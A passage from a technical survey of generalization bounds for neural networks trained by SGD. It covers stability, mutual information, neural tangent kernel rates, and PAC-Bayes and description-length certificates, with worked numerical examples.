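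The loss penalises large outputs on misclassified examples, so the weights shrink during training. If the effective step size decreases like 1/t and the training loss stays above a positive constant, the average squared length of the weights falls at least as fast as 1/t. The actual step size is the effective step size divided by ‖θ‖, so its average is at least of order 1/√t. The projection onto the sphere is used only in the proof, where the stability argument uses the small effective steps.

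Let a be the lowest risk of any weight vector of length 1. The theorem requires H > 2 and the following conditions.

- The labels contain noise, so that a is positive.
- On the sphere, no single loss exceeds b, and the training loss never falls below a/2 during training.
- On the sphere, the gradient is never longer than Λ and stays within ζ of the gradient of some β-smooth function. The tolerance ζ makes room for the kinks of ReLU.

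There are then step sizes of at least order t^((H−4)/2) on average, which is 1/√t for H = 3, such that

E[R(v_T) − R̂(v_T)] ≤ (Λm₂)^(1/(m₁+1)) · (1 + 1/m₁) · T^(m₁/(m₁+1))/n,

with m₁ = 4c(b + β/H)/a and m₂ = 8c(Λ + ζn)/(Ha), for a constant c ≥ 1 that sets the step size.

If ζ is at most 1/n, the bound can go to zero with more than one pass over the data, but the number of passes must grow more slowly than n^(1/m₁). Since b is at least a, m₁ is greater than 4, so n^(1/m₁) is less than 16 for 60,000 examples. If ζ stays fixed as n grows, the bound goes to zero only if SGD makes less than one full pass. A squared ReLU avoids this problem because its gradient has no jumps.

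The theorem also requires a floor on the training loss, so it does not cover networks that fit noisy labels exactly. Ma and colleagues show that some such condition is necessary, because a training loss below a/2 implies a gap of at least a/2. The theorem also does not cover every schedule of order 1/√t, since it fixes the effective steps in advance and lets the actual steps depend on the current length of the weights.

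To compare the schedules, Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Steps of order 1/√t converged faster and gave better accuracy than steps of order 1/t. This shows the practical drawback of the older condition but does not test the new bound. In a second experiment, with a three-layer ReLU network, steps proportional to 1/(t‖θ‖) reached about the same training accuracy as steps of order 1/√t, and both did better than steps of order 1/t.

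Earlier attempts to avoid step sizes that decay as 1/t added noise to SGD, measured generalization by the gradient instead of the loss, or assumed the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. Under this condition, which is closely related to convexity, the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum.

### From the average gap to high probability

Uniform stability limits the average generalization gap, but the average can be zero even if the gap is +0.5 in half of all draws of the training set and −0.5 in the other half. Markov's inequality cannot turn this limit into a high-probability bound, because it applies only to nonnegative quantities and the gap can be negative. Feldman and Vondrák stress that high-probability bounds are necessary when an algorithm runs many times, for instance when someone tunes its settings and keeps the run with the lowest empirical risk.

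Bousquet and Elisseeff obtained such a bound from McDiarmid's inequality. For losses between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes the risk by at most γ and the empirical risk by at most γ + 1/n. The gap therefore changes by at most 2γ + 1/n, and its random fluctuations are of order √n·(γ + 1/n). They are small if γ is of order 1/n. In convex problems, however, the γ that balances stability against learning is usually of order 1/√n, so the bound doesn't shrink as n grows.

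*Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) reduced the margin to order √(γ + 1/n) and proved that the mean square of the gap is at most of order γ² + 1/n. The second bound suggested that the margin should be proportional to γ. Feldman and Vondrak proved this up to logarithmic factors in 2019, and *Sharper bounds for uniformly stable algorithms* then removed one of these factors with a shorter proof based on moments.

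The moment proof approximates the gap by an average of nearly independent terms. For each i, consider the network trained on S with zᵢ replaced by a fresh example. Let gᵢ be its risk minus its loss on zᵢ, averaged over the fresh example. The average of the gᵢ differs from the gap by at most 2γ. Since the network was not trained on zᵢ, gᵢ has mean zero when the other examples are fixed. Changing any one of the other examples changes gᵢ by at most 2γ.

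The proof then removes the dependence between the terms in log₂ n stages, grouping the examples into pairs, then fours, then eights, until one group contains them all. Each stage adds an amount of order pγ to the L^p norm of the gap. Summing these amounts avoids the extra logarithmic factor that a union bound over failure probabilities would introduce.

*Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* replaces the stages with a single estimate of an exponential moment. For every p ≥ 2 and losses between 0 and 1,

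‖R(A(S)) − R̂(A(S))‖_p ≤ 33pγ + √(2p/n).

Markov's inequality with p of order ln(1/δ) turns this into a tail bound. The table compares the successive results at 95% confidence for γ = 1/√n. The values include the remaining terms and all constants, where the proofs give them.

| Year of result | Order of the term with γ | Margin, n = 60,000 | Margin, n = 60 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | γ·√(n·ln(1/δ)) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
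| 2018 | √(γ·ln(1/δ)) | no constant given | no constant given |
| 2019, first | γ·ln n·ln(n/δ) | no constant given | no constant given |
| 2019, second | γ·ln n·ln(1/δ) | 18 | 0.93 |
| 2026 | γ·ln(1/δ) | 1.1 | 0.036 |

At 60,000 examples, all three computable margins are vacuous, and the second 2019 result is worse than the 2002 one. But the newer bounds improve with more data. The order of the 2026 bound cannot be improved at a fixed confidence level, because Liu and Lu constructed uniformly stable algorithms whose gap is of order γ + 1/√n with constant probability.

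SGD has a second source of randomness, the order of the examples. Yuan and Li (2023), in *L₂-Uniform Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, note that defining stability as an average over this randomness guarantees a small gap only on average over runs. Feldman and Vondrák address this by showing that, for most standard ways of drawing batches, the distance between two coupled runs is rarely far from its average. For smooth convex losses, their high-probability bound for SGD is worse than the average bound by at most a logarithmic factor.

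### Stability on typical data

A weaker condition, L_q-stability, replaces the largest possible change in the loss with the q-th root of its average q-th power over random data. Take the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. Its uniform stability is 1, because replacing an example can flip the prediction right next to it. For a random new input, though, the replacement matters only if the old or the new example is the closest one, which has a probability of at most 2/n. With 60,000 examples the L_q change is then at most 0.006 for q = 2 and 0.36 for q = 10. Higher moments, which high confidence requires, are more sensitive to rare large changes. (The rule has zero training error, so this kind of stability supports a leave-one-out estimate of its risk instead of the empirical risk.)

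Researchers had long derived generalization bounds with exponentially small failure probabilities only from uniform stability. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Exponential Efron-Stein Inequality for L_q Stable Learning Rules*, derived such bounds from L_q-stability and applied them to ridge regression with unbounded labels, which uniform stability cannot handle. Yuan and Li (2023), in *Exponential Generalization Bounds with Near-Optimal Rates for L_q-Stable Algorithms*, later matched the near-optimal rates known for uniform stability. According to *Boosting the Confidence of Generalization for L₂-Stable Randomized Learning Algorithms* (2022), exponential bounds of this kind remained little explored for SGD.

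### Mutual information

Xu and Raginsky (2017) bound the average gap using the mutual information I between the training set S and the final parameters θ, which measures how strongly S and θ depend on each other. It is zero if they are independent, and at most ln N if θ can take only N values. Unlike uniform stability, mutual information depends on the data distribution, so it can be small for correct labels and large for random ones.

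The proof compares the actual pair (S, θ) with an independent pair, in which the parameters come from training on some other dataset. For any quantity F that depends on both and any λ > 0, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives

λ·E[F] ≤ I + ln E′[exp(λF)],

where E averages over the actual pair and E′ over the independent one. Take F = R(θ) − R̂(θ). For the independent pair, Hoeffding's setting applies: θ is fixed in advance, and F is an average of n independent terms with mean zero. If the loss has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the logarithm is at most λ²σ²/(2n). Dividing by λ gives

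E[R(θ) − R̂(θ)] ≤ I/λ + λσ²/(2n),

and the best choice, λ = √(2nI)/σ, turns the right-hand side into √(2σ²I/n). The same argument applied to −F bounds the gap in the other direction.

For losses between 0 and 1, σ is 1/2 and the bound is √(I/(2n)). The bound is fairly tight for the best of 1,000 coin-flipping classifiers on 100 examples. The choice of classifier carries at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats of information, so the average gap is at most 0.19, and the typical gap is 0.16.

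The inequality also gives a lower limit on I, and so on how much a network must have memorised. A gap of 90 points on 50,000 randomly labelled images requires at least 81,000 nats, or 1.6 per image, where each random label from ten classes contains 2.3 nats. The gap of 14 points with correct labels requires only about 2,000 nats in total. A certificate, however, needs an upper limit on I.

### Noise and surrogate paths

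For noiseless SGD, I may have no finite upper limit in general. Suppose the inputs are real numbers with a continuous distribution and SGD starts from a fixed point. For each order of the examples, the final parameters are then an exact function of the data, so their infinitely many digits can contain unlimited information about it, much as the exact average of some real numbers contains unlimited information about those numbers. Rounding the parameters of the running example to 32 bits limits I to 250,700 nats, which gives a margin of 1.45, the same as counting the settings.

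Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018) studied versions of SGD that add random noise at every step. If step t adds independent normal noise with standard deviation sₜ to each parameter, the data can influence that step only through a gradient move of length at most ηₜΛ, partly hidden by the noise. The information from the separate steps adds up to at most

I ≤ Σ ηₜ²Λ²/(2sₜ²),

provided that the choice of examples does not depend on the parameters. This requires neither convexity nor smoothness. With Λ = 1, a constant step size of 0.01 and noise of standard deviation 0.1, ten passes over 60,000 examples give at most 3,000 nats and an average gap of at most 0.16. For comparison, the stability argument for non-convex losses allowed a factor of e^600 in a single pass.

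The noise is unrealistically large, though. Across 11,301 parameters, the noise in one step has a length of about 10.6, a thousand times the longest possible gradient step. After ten passes, the noise alone would have moved a typical parameter by 77, far outside the box from −2 to 2.

Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021) add noise only in the proof. SGD runs as usual, and the analysis follows a surrogate path that adds accumulated noise ξ to its parameters. The gap of the real network then splits into three parts:

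E[R(θ) − R̂(θ)] = E[R(θ+ξ) − R̂(θ+ξ)] + E[R(θ) − R(θ+ξ)] + E[R̂(θ+ξ) − R̂(θ)].

The information bound controls the first part, which decreases as the noise grows. The other two parts measure how much the noise changes the loss at the end of training, and they usually increase with the noise. An intermediate noise level gives the best bound, and this bound is small if the network ends in a flat region, where moderate noise hardly affects the loss. The bound also depends on how much the gradients vary between examples and how sensitive they are to small shifts along the path. These are all properties of the path SGD takes, whereas Λ and β have to cover every parameter setting.

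### Lower bounds in convex problems

Convex problems are a test of these methods because the correct answer is known. If the loss is convex with bounded gradients and the parameters lie in a bounded region, one pass of SGD with steps of order 1/√n has excess risk of order 1/√n in any dimension. No algorithm can guarantee a better rate under these assumptions.

Haghifam and colleagues (2023) proved that the mutual-information bound and several of its refinements cannot establish the optimal rate for gradient descent, although stability arguments can. Applying these bounds to a surrogate, made by adding normal noise to the final parameters, does not help. Livni (2023) proved that in some convex problems, the mutual information between the training sample and the learned parameters must grow with the dimension for any algorithm that reaches a low risk. When the dimension grows in proportion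 to the sample size n, the mutual information divided by n does not go to zero, so the bound stays large even though SGD learns well.

More training on the same data can also genuinely hurt. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, construct convex losses for which, from the end of the second pass onwards, the excess risk is at least of order

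η√T + 1/(ηT)

with probability 1/2, up to a constant maximum. With the step size 1/√n that is ideal for one pass, η√T is of order 1 after two passes, so the second pass can undo everything that the first achieved. The best step size for a planned second pass is of order T^(−3/4), and the excess risk is then of order n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2).

This is consistent with the bounds for smooth convex losses, because the constructed losses have kinks. Two runs on either side of a kink can take a shared step in opposite directions, even if they are almost at the same point. In the formula for the squared distance after a shared step, convexity still keeps the middle term from increasing the distance, but the last term can add 4η²Λ². After T steps the runs can be 2ηΛ√T apart, which explains the term η√T. Vansover-Hager and colleagues use this stability argument to prove an upper bound of the same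 order for a moderate number of passes.

In this construction, each example is a random subset of more than 2ⁿ directions and includes each one with probability 1/2. Moving far enough in a direction raises the loss on the examples that include it. With this many directions, the probability is at least 1/2 that some direction is missing from all n training examples. SGD can move in that direction without raising the training loss in this way, but about half of all new examples include it.

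During the first pass, the parameters change only slightly, but these changes encode which examples SGD has seen. From the second pass on, the gradients steer SGD towards a missing direction because they depend on the current parameters. If SGD instead draws examples at random with replacement from a training set of size n, the same effect appears after order n·ln n steps, when it has probably seen every example. The problem has about 512 times as many parameters as training examples.

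The first pass performs well because each example is new when SGD uses it, so the gradient of its loss is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the risk. This argument does not involve the generalization gap, which can be large. In another example by Vansover-Hager and colleagues, one pass with steps of order 1/√n reaches a near-optimal risk, while the empirical risk stays above its minimum by a constant. Stability bounds treat all passes alike, so they do not reflect the good performance of the first pass and become tight only after the second pass.

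The examples use specially constructed convex losses, so they do not show that SGD overfits this quickly on neural networks. How fast the risk can increase during the second pass also remains open, as do the exact rates for smooth convex losses.

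## Rates proved for very wide networks trained by gradient descent

Stability bounds for SGD are much stronger when the loss is convex. The loss of a very wide network can be nearly convex during training, because the network can fit its training data while each parameter hardly changes. For such networks, several theorems bound the excess risk, including the optimisation error, without relying on random restarts.

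### The neural tangent kernel

Consider a network with one hidden layer of w neurons,

f(x) = (1/√w)·Σᵣ aᵣ·σ(vᵣ·x),

where σ is a smooth activation function, vᵣ contains the incoming weights of neuron r, and each aᵣ is +1 or −1. Suppose training moves every vᵣ by a distance of order 1/√w. Each neuron's contribution to the output then changes by order 1/w. If all w changes point the same way, the output changes by order 1, which is enough to fit the labels. The curvature of σ matters only through the square of the movement, so its total effect is of order w · (1/√w) · (1/w) = 1/√w. In a wide enough network this is negligible, and the output is almost a linear function of the parameters.

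One can therefore replace the network with its linear approximation around the initial parameters θ₀,

f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

This function can be highly nonlinear in x, but it is linear in θ, so the squared loss is convex. The entries of ∇f(x; θ₀) act as fixed features of the input, and training only chooses how to weight them. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018, is the inner product of these features for two inputs:

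k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

It measures how strongly a gradient step on x′ changes the output at x. The kernel depends on the random initial parameters, but it approaches a fixed function as the width grows. If the initial output is zero and the loss is half the squared error, full gradient descent on the linear approximation becomes kernel gradient descent:

gₜ₊₁(x) = gₜ(x) − (η/n)·Σᵢ (gₜ(xᵢ) − yᵢ)·k(xᵢ, x).

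Each training example corrects the prediction at x in proportion to its own current error and its similarity to x, as measured by k.

*Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, a review by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives a typical theorem for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For any tolerance, the predictions of a wide enough network stay within that tolerance of the kernel's at every input throughout training, with high probability. The theorem does not specify how wide the network has to be.

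### From SGD to kernel gradient descent

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks*, prove a version with an explicit width for deep networks trained by SGD. The inputs lie on the unit sphere and the labels between −1 and 1. All hidden layers have width w, and the output weights stay at their initial values. The activation function and its first two derivatives must be bounded, which allows tanh but not ReLU. Each SGD step uses one training example, drawn at random with replacement.

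Let f_T be the network after T steps of SGD, and g_T the result of T steps of kernel gradient descent with the same step size and the infinite-width kernel. With high probability over the initial parameters and the data, the squared L² distance between them, averaged over SGD's random choices, is at most of order

C^L·d·(ηT)⁵/w + η,

ignoring logarithms, where C depends on the activation function. The first term vanishes as the width grows. The second comes from the randomness of SGD, and only a smaller step size reduces it. The proof makes four comparisons.

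1. The network stays close to its linear approximation, because a bound on the second derivatives near θ₀ limits the curvature along SGD's path.
2. The linear approximation stays close to SGD with the finite-width kernel.
3. With that kernel, SGD stays close to full gradient descent. The noise in each step averages to zero and leaves an error of order η.
4. The finite-width kernel differs from its limit by order √(d/w) for every pair of inputs, apart from a factor C^L. If two kernels differ by at most ε, their predictions differ by at most order (ηT)²·ε.

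The last hidden layer starts with pairs of neurons that have the same incoming weights and opposite output weights, so that the initial output is zero. This also makes the initial gradient zero for all earlier layers. The kernel therefore contains only the features of the last hidden layer, and the earlier layers act as an almost fixed random transformation of the input.

### Capacity, smoothness and the rate

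To bound the excess risk, Zhou and colleagues combine this distance with known results about kernel gradient descent. Any target can be split into patterns, the kernel's eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ. One step of gradient descent shrinks the error in a pattern by a factor of about 1 − ηλ. After T steps, it has largely learned the patterns with λ above 1/(ηT) and has learned little of the others.

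- The capacity γ, between 0 and 1, limits how many patterns gradient descent learns, which is at most of order (ηT)^γ. Formally, Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + λ) ≤ c·λ^(−γ) for some constant c and all λ > 0. For a bounded kernel, γ = 1 always satisfies this condition.
- The source condition β > 0 measures how smooth the target is from the kernel's point of view. If cᵢ is the target's coefficient on pattern i, then Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ^(2β) must be below a fixed limit. The part of the target that gradient descent has not yet learned then has a squared size of at most order (ηT)^(−2β).

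Each learned pattern also picks up some of the noise in the labels, which adds about 1/n to the risk. Ignoring logarithms, the excess risk of kernel gradient descent is therefore of order

(ηT)^γ/n + (ηT)^(−2β).

Longer training raises the first term and lowers the second. They are equal when ηT = n^(1/(2β+γ)), and the excess risk is then of order

n^(−2β/(2β+γ)),

provided that 2β + γ is greater than 1. SGD on the network reaches the same rate with a step size of order n^(−2β/(2β+γ)) and a step count of order n^((2β+1)/(2β+γ)). The step size has the same order as the rate because SGD's noise adds an error of order η.

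For β = 1/2 and γ = 1, the rate is n^(−1/2). With n = 50,000 and all constants set to 1, the step size is 0.0045 and training takes 50,000 steps, or one pass over the data. Gradient descent learns about 224 patterns, and both terms of the excess risk are 0.0045. One pass of SGD on a convex loss has the same rate and the same order of step size, as expected, since the network behaves like a linear method. Full gradient descent needs 224 steps, but each uses all 50,000 examples, so it computes 224 times as many gradients. When γ is below 1, SGD needs more than one pass, for example about 37 passes when β = γ = 1/2.

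This rate is minimax-optimal, meaning that no method can achieve a better exponent for the largest expected excess risk over all targets and distributions that satisfy the conditions. A method can still do much better on particular targets. Kernel gradient descent was already known to be minimax-optimal, so the theorem shows that a wide network matches its kernel, not that it does better. The bound for the network is optimal only in its dependence on n, because it also contains a factor C^L that grows exponentially with depth.

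Nobody knows β, since it depends on the unknown target, but the capacity is known in some cases. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks*, a companion paper on ReLU networks, cite a result that for one hidden layer and inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, the eigenvalues fall like i^(−d/(d−1)). This gives γ = (d−1)/d, which is 0.9 for d = 10 inputs and close to 1 for most realistic numbers of inputs.

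### How wide the network must be

The distance between network and kernel must not exceed the rate. For SGD this requires a width of order

C^L·d·n^((2β+5)/(2β+γ)).

For β = 1/2 and γ = 1 the exponent is 3, so 50,000 examples require a width of about 10¹⁴, not counting the factors C^L and d. Two neighbouring hidden layers of this width have about 10²⁸ weights between them, 10¹⁶ times as many as a network with a trillion parameters. Smoother targets require less width, about 290 million for β = 2. However, the exponent is always greater than 1, so the theorem never covers a network narrower than the number of examples.

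Full gradient descent requires a width of n^2.5, or about 6 × 10¹¹, instead of n³. The squared distance between the final and initial parameters is then at most about 900. If this change is spread over the weights between two hidden layers, each weight typically changes by less than 10⁻¹⁰ from an initial size of about 1.

For ReLU networks, the companion paper replaces the exponential dependence on depth with a polynomial one. However, ReLU's kink slows the kernel's convergence from order w^(−1/2) to w^(−1/6), and the required width rises to n^7.5.

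These conditions are sufficient but may be much stronger than necessary. Zhou and colleagues used full gradient descent to train networks of width 64 to 512 on a simple function of five inputs, and even at these widths, the wider networks followed the kernel more closely.

### Classification with a margin

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, obtain a faster rate under a stronger assumption. The initial gradient features must separate the two classes: some weighting of these features, of total length 1, classifies every training example correctly by at least a fixed margin. With the logistic loss and full gradient descent, the risk averaged over the training steps is then at most of order

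L⁶/(n · margin²),

ignoring logarithms. The rate is 1/n instead of n^(−1/2), and the dependence on n and the margin is nearly optimal. A low training error requires a width of order L¹⁶/margin⁸, but the bound on the risk requires n³·d times as much.

The team tested the rate on data whose label depends on only two of the d input coordinates. For such data, 1/margin is at most of order d, so the bound is of order d²/n. Networks with one hidden layer of width 128 had a test error of about 0.15·d²/n. For d = 6 and n = 64, the factors of n, d and the margin in the width condition multiply to about 3 × 10¹², so the rate held at a width far below what the proof requires.

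### Sums of many small networks

Michael Kohler and his co-authors avoid conditions that depend on the kernel. *Analysis of the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2022) sets out the question behind their work, which is whether an over-parameterised network that starts from random weights has good statistical properties after a suitable number of gradient steps. *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (Kohler, 2025) answers it for targets with p derivatives in the classical sense, where p is at least 1/2 and need not be a whole number. In 1982, Charles Stone proved that the minimax rate for such targets is n^(−2p/(2p+d)). Kohler's estimator comes within a factor n^ε of this rate for any ε > 0.

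The estimator is a weighted sum of N small networks that run in parallel, with logistic activation functions and output weights that start at zero. If N is large enough, some weighted sum with weights close to their starting values is likely to approximate the target well, and gradient descent finds suitable output weights. Training the inner weights hardly matters, and Kohler notes that the same rate holds if they stay at their random initial values.

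N grows only polynomially with n, but the exponent must exceed about four times the number of weights in one small network. For d = 2 and p = 1, N must grow faster than n⁴⁶⁷⁸. As with random restarts, N must be this large because random weights rarely land near good values. The table compares the theorems in cases where every result except the one for classification has a rate of n^(−1/2), or nearly so. The sizes omit constants and factors for depth, input dimension and margin.

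| Theorem | Case | Rate | Size for n = 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, smooth activation, SGD | β = 1/2, γ = 1 | n^(−1/2) | width 10¹⁴ |
| Zhou and colleagues, ReLU, SGD | β = 1/2, γ = 1 | n^(−1/2) | width 2 × 10³⁵ |
| Li and colleagues, ReLU, classification | fixed margin | 1/n | width 10¹⁴ |
| Kohler, sum of small networks | p = 1, d = 2 | n^(−1/2+ε) | 10²¹'⁹⁸² small networks |

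Kohler's assumption is easier to interpret. He objects that smoothness conditions defined through a kernel make theorems hard to interpret, and this objection also applies to β. However, his rate suffers from the curse of dimensionality. With ten inputs and p = 1, the rate is n^(−1/6), so halving the excess risk takes 64 times as many examples. Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, prove that if the inputs lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the rate depends on the dimension of that surface rather than the number of input coordinates. On a two-dimensional surface, halving the excess risk takes about four times as many examples. Their theorem also allows dependent observations, such as a time series, if the dependence fades exponentially over time.

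### Networks that learn features

The main objection to the kernel theory is that real networks change their features during training, while a fixed kernel cannot adapt to the target. On the sphere, the infinite-width kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, so it treats all directions alike. For inputs spread uniformly over the sphere in 100 dimensions, there are 5,049 independent quadratic patterns, all with the same eigenvalue. If the label depends only on the square of the first coordinate, kernel gradient descent still learns all 5,049 at the same speed and fits noise in the other 5,048. A network can avoid fitting much of this noise by turning its first-layer weights towards the first coordinate.

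Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared a convolutional network with its kernels on realistic synthetic images of dogs and horses. They trained them all with the same optimiser settings and fitted a power law to the test error.

| Method | Test error falls like | Examples needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | n^(−0.307) | 10 times as many |
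| Infinite-width kernel | n^(−0.213) | 26 times as many |
| Finite network's initial kernel | n^(−0.185) | 42 times as many |

The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed the width, the learning rate or the optimiser within practical ranges. With a fixed training set, widening the network first lowered its test error and then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel, so the very wide networks that the theorems describe generalized worse than those of moderate width. Vyas and colleagues point out that the kernel approximation applies when the width is much larger than the number of examples, while nearly all over-parameterised networks in practice are much narrower than that. They do not claim that their findings hold for every dataset and architecture.

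Kim (2020), in *A Revision of Neural Tangent Kernel-based Approaches for Neural Networks*, cites experiments with few training examples in which the kernel outperformed both its corresponding network and random forests. This is compatible with the power laws, since a method whose error falls more slowly as data is added can still have a lower error when there is little data. The proofs of these rates still show that SGD can train some heavily over-parameterised networks to a low risk. They don't explain why networks often do better than their kernels, and Zhou and colleagues call guarantees with substantial feature learning an important open problem.

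Some theory goes beyond fixed features. With a smaller initial scale, even infinitely wide networks can learn features, and the mean-field approach studies such limits. Kohler warns that it is unclear how closely limiting models match the networks people use. In a result described in the review by Li and colleagues, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024) train the features in one layer and then apply ridge regression with the resulting kernel. They bound the excess risk for an example in which the target is a single neuron. Li and colleagues also propose a simplified model in which training can rotate and rescale the features, but they present it as a prototype, not a guarantee for neural networks.

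If a target function of ten inputs is a composition of functions of two variables each, with p = 1, the network with the lowest empirical risk in a suitable family achieves a rate of about n^(−1/2) instead of n^(−1/6). Kohler and colleagues note that nobody knows whether gradient descent can match the n^(−1/2) rate without the network size or the number of steps growing exponentially with n.

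## Bounds from PAC-Bayes and description length

A description-length bound gives each network in a family its own margin, instead of the single margin that a uniform bound gives the whole family. The margin is small for a network with a short description. Such bounds gave the first informative guarantees for over-parameterised networks trained with SGD on real images, and they now extend to language models.

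### Bits instead of parameters

Suppose we fix a code before seeing the data. The code assigns each predictor f in a countable family a string of C(f) bits, and no string is the beginning of another. A long run of fair coin flips starts with the string for f with probability 2^(−C(f)). Since the run can start with at most one of the strings, these probabilities add up to at most 1.

For one fixed predictor with losses between 0 and 1, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality is

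P(R(f) − R̂(f) > ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²).

The bound for a finite family gave each of its N predictors an equal share, δ/N, of the failure probability. Here f gets the share δ·2^(−C(f)). Setting the right-hand side equal to this share and solving for ε gives the margin. The shares add up to at most δ, so by the union bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, every predictor in the family satisfies

R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √((C(f)·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

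Training may use the data to pick any predictor in the family, but the code itself must not depend on the data.

The bound depends on the number of bits, not the number of parameters. At 95% confidence, a gap of 0.1 on 50,000 training images allows only about 1,400 bits. For the small Inception network, which has 1.6 million parameters, that is less than one bit per thousand parameters.

### A compressed version of the running example

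Suppose someone prunes the running network until only 1,130 of its 11,301 parameters are nonzero, then rounds each of these to one of 16 values fixed in advance. A description of the result has three parts:

- 14 bits for the number of nonzero parameters;
- about 5,300 bits for their positions;
- 4 bits for each value, or 4,520 in total.

That makes about 9,800 bits, compared with 361,632 for the original parameters at 32 bits each. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 0.24, compared with the bound of 1.45 from counting 32-bit settings. If training also chooses the 16 values, the description must include them. At 32 bits each, they add 512 bits, and the bound is still 0.24.

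Pruning down to 113 parameters would shorten the description to about 1,400 bits and reduce the margin to 0.09. But heavier pruning usually raises the empirical risk, which is the other term of the bound. The guarantee also applies only to the compressed network, not to the network before pruning. With an empirical risk of 0.03 and a margin of 0.24, the compressed network has a risk of at most 0.27.

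Descriptions can be much shorter if most of the predictor is fixed in advance. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, keep a language model fixed and choose only its prompt, for the task of detecting hate speech. They also use a language model to encode the prompt, so that a prompt with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" takes 25 bits. Its error rate is 13.1% on at most 160 training examples and 11.2% on test data, and the bound is 46.8% at 90% confidence. A prompt optimised for training accuracy alone has a lower training error, 8.7%, but it is longer and takes 120 bits. Its test error is 14.1% and its bound is vacuous. These guarantees require that the language models did not learn from the same labelled examples. The dataset is public, so this condition may not hold.

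### PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extends the argument from single predictors to probability distributions over parameters. The prior P is a distribution fixed before seeing the data. The posterior Q is any distribution chosen afterwards, and despite its name it need not come from Bayes' rule. Q defines a randomised network, which draws fresh parameters from Q for every prediction. Let R(Q) and R̂(Q) be its risk and empirical risk, averaged over these draws. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

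KL(Q‖P) = E[ln(q(θ)/p(θ))], with θ drawn from Q,

measures how far Q has moved from P, where q and p are the two densities. It is zero only if Q equals P.

The sharpest standard version of the theorem measures the gap with the same divergence between two error rates,

kl(r‖s) = r·ln(r/s) + (1−r)·ln((1−r)/(1−s)).

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, state it as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training set, every posterior Q satisfies

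kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n.

The proof has four steps.

1. For one fixed θ, the average of exp(n·kl(R̂(θ)‖R(θ))) over training sets is at most 2√n.
2. P does not depend on the data, so the same limit holds if we also average over θ drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P is then at most 2√n/δ, except with probability δ.
3. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which also gave the mutual-information bound, converts an average over P into an average over Q at a cost of KL(Q‖P).
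4. The function kl is convex, so its value at the average error rates is at most its average value.

To get a certificate, one computes the right-hand side and finds the largest R(Q) that satisfies the inequality. A simpler but looser version follows from kl(r‖s) ≥ 2(r−s)²:

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √([KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)]/(2n)).

The kl form and the simpler version differ most for small error rates. If the empirical risk is zero and the right-hand side of the theorem is 0.01, the kl form limits the risk to 1.0% and the simpler version to 7.1%.

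### Why the network has to be random

If Q puts all its weight on one predictor f in a countable family and P(f) = 2^(−C(f)), then KL(Q‖P) = C(f)·ln 2, so the PAC-Bayes bound reduces to the description-length bound up to a small term. But with real-valued parameters and a continuous prior, a Q concentrated on a single network has infinite KL divergence from P, for the same reason that the mutual information of noiseless SGD can be infinite. Adding noise to the parameters makes the divergence finite.

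Suppose the prior for one parameter is normal with standard deviation 0.1, and training moves the parameter by 0.1. If the posterior's standard deviation is 0.01, this parameter adds 2.3 nats to the divergence. If the network works equally well with noise of 0.1, the posterior's standard deviation can be 0.1, and the parameter adds only 0.5 nats. A parameter that training does not need to move, and that tolerates noise as large as the prior's, adds nothing.

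The divergence can therefore be small even for a network with millions of parameters, if the network lies in a large region of networks that perform about as well. If Q is the prior restricted to a region with prior probability q, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/q).

The guarantee applies to the randomised network but not to the original network without noise. For two classes, a majority vote over many draws from Q is wrong only where at least half of the draws are wrong, so its risk is at most 2R(Q).

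### The first informative bounds for large networks

In the early 2000s, Langford and Caruana applied PAC-Bayes to networks with two hidden units. They measured how much noise each parameter tolerated before the training error rose. This does not work in an over-parameterised network, because changing a single parameter often has a negligible effect.

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy instead minimised the bound itself by gradient descent. They first trained networks with SGD to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, on 55,000 MNIST images. Then they added independent normal noise to every parameter and adjusted the means and noise levels to minimise a smooth version of the bound. The prior was also normal, centred on the random starting parameters, so a parameter that training had hardly moved added little to the bound.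 They chose the prior's variance from a fixed list after training, and used a union bound to account for that choice.

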